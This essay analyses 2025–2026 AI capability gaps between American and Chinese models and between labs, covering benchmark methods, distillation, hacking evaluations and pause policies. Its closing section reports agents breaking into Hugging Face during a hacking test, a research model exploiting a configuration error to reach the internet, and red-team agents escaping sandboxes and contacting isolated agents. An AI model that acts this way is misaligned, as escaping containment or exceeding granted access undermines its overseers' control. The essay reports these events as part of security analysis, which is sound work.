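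The National Academies report calls the F-117's role in the war decisive. But guided weapons made up only about 8 percent of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used, and American auditors later found that the military and its contractors had overstated some of the results. The coalition had also had five months to prepare, and it fought in open desert against an isolated opponent. In central Europe, clouds, forests and towns would have hidden many targets, and Soviet forces would have attacked the airfields.

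Guida thinks it unfair to compare any of these technologies with the atomic bomb, because normal military technology takes time to spread through a force before it gives a large advantage. The dates support him, since the war came almost 14 years after Brown took office and more than seven years after the F-117 entered service. The Soviet Union had that time to respond, and Ogarkov gave his public warning nearly seven years before the war. The lead lasted because Soviet industry couldn't close it. Russia didn't receive its first production stealth fighter until the end of 2020, 37 years after the F-117 became operational.

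After the Soviet collapse, Ogarkov's view became widespread among Russian officers. A Department of Defense study reports that they believed superiority in the new kind of war depended on superior reconnaissance and command systems, and that they compared the effects of information technologies to those of weapons of mass destruction.

The United States gained much less from its lead against the Soviet Union than against Iraq. It never used the lead to deliver the checkmate Andropov had feared. Soviet leaders got the Pershing II removed through a 1987 treaty, under which they gave up a larger number of their own missiles. American technology may have helped convince some Soviet officers that the economy needed reform, and so made it easier for Gorbachev to begin. But the country also faced low oil revenues, a costly war in Afghanistan and national independence movements, so it is hard to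 give precision weapons much credit for its collapse.

Soviet nuclear weapons limited what the Americans could do with their advantage. The better NATO became at destroying Soviet armies, the more reason Soviet leaders would have had to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. To prevent that, the United States would have needed to destroy nearly all Soviet missiles and submarines before they could fire, which precision weapons could not do (whether AI might one day help is a separate question). In 1993 Russia abandoned the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia now relied on nuclear weapons to make up for its weaker conventional forces, as NATO had done when the Soviet Union had more tanks.

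## The gap between American and Chinese AI models, 2025–2026

Chinese AI developers have stayed much closer to their American rivals than Soviet chip engineers did, even though the United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips since October 2022. The Soviet engineers fell further behind while copying American chipmakers. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model (the most capable model of its time) since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

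### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI had introduced the first of them only the previous September. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it.

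A week later, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in value in one day. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls this the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history. DeepSeek had claimed that training cost about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions, and investors feared that developers would soon need far fewer chips. But the $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, not the earlier research and experiments.

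Some people in the field thought R1 was roughly on trend. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that he would have expected about as low a cost, since training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wanted stricter chip controls, so he had reasons to play down its progress. Later measurements support him on the main point, that R1 was close to the frontier but behind it. On Epoch's index it scores 139.3, between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its o1 of December. Sputnik, to which people compared R1, was ahead of anything the United States had. DeepSeek had also put a preview of R1 online in November.

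The US government could have known most of this quickly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, examined DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. Commerce Department leaders then went months without deciding what to do with the results. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

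### From R1 to Kimi K3

Over the following year, several Chinese companies held the domestic lead in turn. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the best Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took the domestic lead in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took it in June.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, ranked K3 third in the world. On 22 July, Chow wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks"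 and that this had surprised many in Washington (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test published the next day, gave a different picture. Testers gave the models 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. On average, the most capable models built attacks that let the attacker run any code, the worst outcome for a victim, for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. K3 did so for none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5.

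By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models. A ranking is a poor guide to the size of a lead. One company can push a rival down several places by releasing several better models, and the model in third place may be just behind the first or far behind it.

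By late November, the leading American model on the index, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggested the gap could grow to nine months. Artificial Analysis had since changed its tests, which lowered the Chinese scores somewhat. Between July and November, commentators' figures for the gap rose from weeks to a possible nine months, but the actual gap probably changed much less.

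### How to measure a gap in months

The usual way to measure the gap is to count the time between a follower's release and the date the leader first matched its score. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, was the first American model to score at least that high, on 18 November 2025. The difference is 153 days, or about five months.

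The result is sensitive to small errors. If K2.6 had scored 150.0 instead of 151.6, the first American model at its level would have been GPT-5, from 7 August 2025, and the gap would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6, so a difference of 1.6 points is well within the margin of error. The top of that range is higher than the score of any American model then on the market. (Some of the error is probably common to all the models, which would make the comparison between them more reliable than the ranges suggest.)

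It also matters which American model the analyst counts from. R1's score of 139.3 falls between o1-mini, at 136.6, and o1, at 142.7. Counting from o1, the first American model to reach R1's level, R1 was five weeks behind. Counting from o1-mini, the last one it had beaten, it was a little over four months behind. If American progress between the two was steady, the frontier passed 139.3 in late October 2024, about three months before R1. Epoch's minimum gap of four months fits the second way of counting. (These scores come from two editions of the index, which differ slightly.)

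Another way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's rate of improvement, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. K2.6 was about six points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best American model at the time, which again gives about five months. The methods don't always agree so closely. Epoch finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have lagged by eight points on average, which would be almost seven months at that rate, but it puts their average lag at four months. The choice of method can therefore change the estimate by about three months even when the test scores are the same.

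### Why the estimates differ

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told a Harvard audience on 5 October 2026 that the American lead was "probably somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). That is close to the middle of the published estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap only on hacking tasks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI has measured it on both hacking and general ability, most recently in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

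| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026), general ability | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
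| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Estimates of the gap depend most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests; on one mathematics exam it scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers choose which results to publish, and their models may have been trained on public test questions or similar ones. CAISI, an American government office, also has an interest in the outcome, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

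CAISI combines these scores into one number per model by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success on a given task. If V4 Pro completes a task half of the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it about 93 percent of the time. This capability gap corresponded to a lead of eight months.

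The gap also varies by field. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall, though its lag in hacking depended on the task. AISI found that it matched models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but only matched one released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the long attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag there was longer than the headline range of four to seven months. AISI cautions that all these comparisons are with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. K3's failure on the 41 vulnerabilities suggests that Chinese developers hadn't matched those jumps by July.

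People often use "open-weight" and "Chinese" interchangeably, which does little harm at present because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch's data for April 2026, the open-weight K2.6 also scores slightly higher than Qwen 3.6 Max, Alibaba's best model at the time. But OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models too, and Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its models private. If Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, the open-weight gap would widen without any widening of the Chinese gap.

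All these figures are also based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. To account for this, it adds two months to the American lead, for a total of about nine months. The two-month figure is the author's own estimate, which outsiders can't check.

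Percentages are the least useful measure of the gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the performance gap fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October, "the lowest on record". Yet *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall from 9 percent to 2 percent that had already happened by 2025. These figures come from different tests, and the size of a percentage gap depends mostly on how hard the test is. On easy tests, all the models score near 100 and the gap disappears.

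### What could make the lead last or fade

Abiri argues that a lead in AI is not worth sacrificing safety for, because capabilities spread within months. Any particular capability does spread that quickly, but by the time a Chinese company has matched an American model, there is usually a better American model, so a lead of a few months can last for years. A seven-month lead is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, it amounts to about eight points, compared with three and a half at the six points a year that Epoch finds for models without reasoning.

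The main reason for the lead is computing power. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute calculates from the past relation between computing power and capability that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, so other factors must be helping the Chinese companies keep up.

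The institute thinks distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, explains Chinese developers' progress. A developer sends an American model many questions, then trains its own model on the answers and any reasoning or actions it can see. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had found 16 million such exchanges with Chinese companies, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, which mainly sought programming skills. A second campaign, by Alibaba, became public in September and involved 151 million exchanges. American agencies issued an advisory about distillation on 8 September, and the US government has accused Chinese developers of practising it on an industrial scale. Several leading Chinese companies deny that it explains their progress.

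The institute estimates that distillation is worth six and a half months. This depends heavily on the 16-fold figure, and Sullivan gave a very different one. He said that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. If that means Chinese developers have 40 percent as much computing power as American ones, the American advantage is only 2.5-fold. The lead should grow with the logarithm of the ratio, because each step up in capability multiplies the computing power required. A 2.5-fold advantage would then be worth a little over four months, which is less than the actual lead, so the calculation would show no benefit from distillation. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Sullivan was talking about a country's chips and the institute about a few companies. Until that is resolved,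 it remains uncertain how much distillation matters.

American companies have started to defend against distillation by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign addresses. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming skills, because a customer who uses it to edit files and run tests on his own computer can see everything it does. By itself, distillation can't take a follower past the model it copies. It may also work less well for hacking, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with it, so there is less to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models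 by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's poor results.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, because a follower gets help in many other ways. It can read about methods that already work instead of paying to find out. It can also wait until the specialised training tasks that American companies buy at high prices become cheap. This is the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison of two cars, except that it blows mostly on the car behind. (Chinese companies publish useful ideas as well, especially about efficiency, and Americans use them.)

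Chinese companies can learn from American models only while those models are ahead. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead as quickly as people think. If American companies held every new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from. The argument is reasonable for delayed releases but weaker for a slowdown in the research itself, because a Chinese company that caught up would still have its own chips and researchers.

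Export controls began to restrict Chinese companies more in late 2026, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to them. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases as a result. The article's nine-month figure is a forecast that assumes the defences against distillation also work. The controls also give China a reason to rely less on American chips, and DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

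Talent seems to matter less over a few months or years. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours notes that more of them are staying there. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Qian also doubts that electricity gives China much of an advantage. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for AI without the chips.

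### Months at the frontier and years of absorption

The strongest reason to doubt that the gap matters is that armed forces and economies take years to absorb a new technology. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed military power, and they expect AI to change it in a similar way, broadly but slowly, and largely through the civilian economy. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't run mainly on electric motors until around 1920. A country that had invented a better generator seven months before its rivals would have gained almost nothing from the head start.

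The American precision weapons programme fits this view, since almost 14 years passed before its weapons were used in a large war, as does the October 2026 Foreign Policy article that recommended comparing how widely each country uses AI. If an army needs ten years to reorganise around AI, a seven-month head start is about 6 percent of that time. An army that reorganises faster would easily overtake the one that started first.

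Hacking is the clearest exception, because an attacker needs only the model, some computing power and a target. One long simulated attack in AISI's tests, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released American models completed it in six and seven. These results show that a better model lets an attacker do more as soon as he has it. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are far from showing that a state could disable a rival's armed forces.

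Defenders have to find the weaknesses in their systems, repair them and replace what they can't repair, and large organisations do this slowly. AISI therefore treats the gap as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have perhaps four to seven months before anyone can download a model of similar ability, with safeguards that are easy to remove. That is too little time for any hospital or ministry that needs a year to update its systems.

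AI research is the other exception, and it matters more to the fear of a runaway lead. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, months before customers or foreign rivals see it. Most of this research is software work, and according to ChinaTalk, programming is the field where Chinese models are closest to American ones. Public rankings support this, and GLM-5.2 reached the top of one for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself. But CAISI's private test, PortBench, shows a much wider gap. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. A company also needs chips to run large numbers of automated researchers, so a large American advantage in computing power would matter more here than in most uses of AI.

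The objection therefore seems right about armies and factories but much weaker for the two uses that people who fear a runaway lead worry about most.

### How Washington and Beijing see the gap

Americans draw opposite conclusions from similar estimates of their country's lead. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. ChinaTalk starts from a lead of six or seven months and concludes that there is room to slow down. At the Harvard forum, Ylli Bajraktari, who once led a national commission on AI, agreed with Sullivan that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

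On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people how large a lead the United States would need before it could regulate more, and no one had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of China no longer depends on measurements, which have consistently shown Chinese models behind. People mistake a Chinese government plan for an achievement, or one successful company for a whole industry. But those who worry have reasons to, since R1 surprised them and benchmarks can miss things.

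Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development, technological self-reliance, control of AI's risks and a global framework for governing it. The government also strongly emphasizes using AI across the economy. Bajraktari sees China's cheap open-weight models as part of an old strategy in which Chinese companies take a foreign technology, build it at home on a large scale and sell it abroad cheaply, as they did with solar panels and drones.

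Chinese state media report that the gap is closing, but at least one senior official has written about American models as a threat. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system. ABC News reports that he named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find weaknesses in software and turn them into weapons. So he had a fair idea of what the leading American models could do, which he could learn from the test results that American companies and government laboratories publish. For unreleased American models, Beijing has to rely on what the companies choose to announce, or on its spies.

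## Leads held by single AI companies in 2026

The leading American AI companies are usually weeks apart. In April 2026, Anthropic took a clear lead in hacking, which worries governments more than most other AI capabilities. The company had to decide what to do with that lead, which might not last until the summer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The British government's AI Security Institute had early access and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute's short exercises require a model to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

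The institute's longer test is the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it later gave to Chinese models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it was given access to the network. They couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

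For about a month, Anthropic was the only company whose model had completed this simulated attack. In May the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By then Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10, according to the institute's report as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Ten attempts per model is a small sample, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large in Anthropic's favour nearly one time in five. The newer version was also the first model to complete the institute's second simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead.

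GPT-5.5 arrived so soon after Mythos Preview that Anthropic probably hadn't found a secret method. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Both models performed well above even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. When two companies jump ahead of a trend within weeks of each other, they have most likely been doing similar things with similar amounts of computing power, as Handel's rule about important weapons would predict.

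### Who could use it

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to certain government agencies, financial institutions and major software providers, so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* calls the model a watershed for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's claim that its model was too dangerous to sell also advertised the model, so others had to decide how far to believe it. *That Mythos moment*, an account of the episode by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes disagreement about how much difference the model made, but finds that governments agreed on the need for independent verification. The British government could get independent verification because its testers had access to the model and had been running the same tests since 2023. Governments without such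 testers had to rely on Anthropic's account or Britain's.

In June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking, as Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. The US government then restricted access to both Fable 5 and its less guarded counterpart, Mythos 5. GKToday's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Cybersecurity Risks* describes this as a decision to bar foreign nationals, but it is a summary on an Indian exam-preparation site and not a strong source. The government lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added more filters to block hacking requests. It later let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a smaller group than before. By November Anthropic was supplying the next versions of Mythos to selected companies in the United States and abroad.

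A foreign bank that wanted to check its own systems with the best available tool needed Anthropic's permission in April and, in effect, the US government's in June. Christiano and Kokotajlo had disagreed about whether a company or a state would end up holding a decisive lead in AI. In this smaller case, the government stepped in after about two months, and Anthropic complied.

On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* adds that they expected hacking abilities like those of the best American models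 to become broadly available in that time. (The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, also breaks into foreign networks, so defence is only half of its interest in the subject.)

The agencies treated the American companies' lead as time for everyone else to prepare, and told organisations that it would run out soon. It had not run out by July, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 still averaged fewer steps of the 32-step attack than Mythos Preview had in April.

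### What a few weeks were worth

Anthropic gained no irreversible power over its rivals, but it didn't seek any, since it gave the tool mostly to defenders. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a less scrupulous owner could have done with the same head start.

A hacking lead of a few weeks can have effects that last much longer. Nobody can take back a stolen file, and a well-hidden intruder may keep access to a network after its owner has fixed the flaw that let him in. Flaws can also stay open for months, as one did in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. OpenAI's AI agents found the flaw while testing the company's own defences, and it could have let an attacker run code on many web systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in their source code in February 2026,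 without knowing that it was a security problem. They didn't release a new version at the time, so users still had the flawed one months later.

An intelligence agency with sole access to such a model for six weeks could therefore have collected a great deal of information. It is doubtful that this would amount to more than very successful spying, because the simulated networks had no defenders on watch.

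A company can also turn a short lead into a long one by spending the extra income on hardware, as the leader does in Sytsma's model. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with reported computing commitments of $895 billion, and a company that can claim the best model presumably finds it easier to raise such sums. But OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in the same month, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). As long as investors are willing to fund several companies, a temporary lead won't prevent the others from buying chips.

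### Seven weeks at the top

A company could lead in hacking while trailing in other skills. For general ability, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI looked at how long each model had held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for about a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times. During that period, the median model led for about seven weeks and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, led for a little over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

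A model's time at the top is a clock-time lead, the time a rival took to pass it. Leads in capability have shrunk too. GPT-4's year at the top amounted to about six points on the index, at the rate of six points a year that Epoch finds for models without reasoning. Seven weeks amounts to just under two points at the recent rate of 14 points a year. In Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars, a wind that pushed both equally would have shortened the lead in time but left the lead in capability about the same. AI companies have converged more than an equal push would explain, partly because GPT-4 had so few serious rivals in 2023.

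The leader of 2024 did not hold on for longer each year, though it should have if being ahead already helped a company get further ahead. This is decent evidence that no company's lead had become self-reinforcing by mid-2026. It doesn't rule this out for later, because in most versions of the argument the feedback gets strong only once AI does most of the research.

The count is an imperfect measure of competition between companies because one OpenAI model can take first place from another. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, it was the first Anthropic model to do so since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier, according to the news site ProPakistani. Many of the changes in between must have involved a few other companies, so companies' leads have probably lasted longer than those of their individual models.

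Many of the changes were also tiny. Fable 5 scored 161 and displaced GPT-5.5 Pro, which had scored 160. One point is less than four weeks of progress at the recent rate and well within the margin of error Epoch gives for a single model, so GPT-5.5 Pro may still have been the better of the two.

No company had a decisive lead by the end of the year. Google's Gemini 4 models led briefly in November before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compiles scores from two tests. Fable 5.2 led the programming test with 69.9 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 61.2. Gemini 4 Carbon led the test of routine business work with 53.9 percent, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4 and GPT-6 Astra with 41.4. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed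 that it beat the best Fable model at multistep professional work for a fraction of the cost.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these rankings leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a routine risk report that it had a model, which it called Model 2, that was stronger than Mythos 5. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported the news and complained that nobody else could try the model.

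Mathematics gives outsiders their best view of unreleased models, because companies like to publish proofs even when they hold back the models that found them. In May 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. The company began training another internal model on 28 August, and 24 days later it announced that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. It acknowledged in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians.

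If people with full access to a model can be surprised by it, foreign intelligence analysts have little chance of forecasting what it will do. OpenAI did disclose its model's results quickly, releasing 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one of those problems, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9 percent of them.

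OpenAI said that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service, but it didn't give the model's name, the prompts or the computing time for each problem. It told *Scientific American* that almost every paper had come from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

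Sutherland's distinction between a result and the ability behind it matters when judging a lead. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing where it came from. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, is an extreme example. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines of computer-readable steps, and by the next day two groups of specialists had certified it with proof-checking software, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No person yet fully understands it. The check established that the theorem is true, but not how much of the work was Claude's, how many attempts failed or what the successful one cost. A rival would need all of that information to estimate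 how capable the model is.

Outsiders also can't tell how long a company has been sitting on a result. Alpöge wrote that he had asked "Dario", apparently the company's head, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the proof, and that "there was a constraint to respect". He didn't explain the constraint. He called the timing "horrible", and the proof came out in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut. (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his statement.)

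The company's public forecasts weren't much help either. In August an unreleased Claude had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of certain numbers, the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, behave as the hypothesis requires, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a full proof. That may well have been right, since Alpöge built on a different approach. But anyone who concluded that a full proof was years away would have been wrong by November.

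A hidden lead in mathematics could also have direct uses, such as breaking codes. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's published results include work on lattice cryptography. Governments are adopting lattice-based codes because they expect them to withstand quantum computers. Nobody has reported that an AI has broken one, but a government that learned how would have good reason to keep it secret, as Britain did with the Bombe for three decades.

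### Pausing only when ahead

Anthropic previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, a pause depends on whether the company has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks later.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic reasoned that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic slowed down to install safeguards and others didn't, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and less responsible companies could take the lead. The company also thought the old rules had given it a motive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

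Critics responded on the forum LessWrong, under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change. One argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did too, it could have said so from the start. He thought the old policy "was communicating itself as an unconditional policy" and considered the change massive. He has a point, since people who joined or trusted the company because it had promised to stop had reason to feel misled, even if stopping alone would have been a mistake.

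The new rule gives Anthropic a motive to understate its lead if it wants to continue training. A company selling shares has the opposite motive, because it wants investors to believe in its lead. Even if the company is entirely honest, its interests may bias its judgement of how far ahead it is.

There are also no good figures for judging whether a lead is significant. If a "significant" lead is one that would let a company pause for six months and still be first, no model on Epoch's list since GPT-4 has had one. Leads in a single field make the judgement harder, because in April Anthropic was clearly ahead in hacking but not clearly ahead in general ability. The biggest difficulty is that Anthropic can't see its competitors' unreleased models any better than the public can. In August it knew about Model 2, but the internal model that would surprise OpenAI's mathematicians a few weeks later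 hadn't started training.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026, each time citing security. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, after adding stronger safeguards.

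Later that month a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found, cut the training systems off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed.

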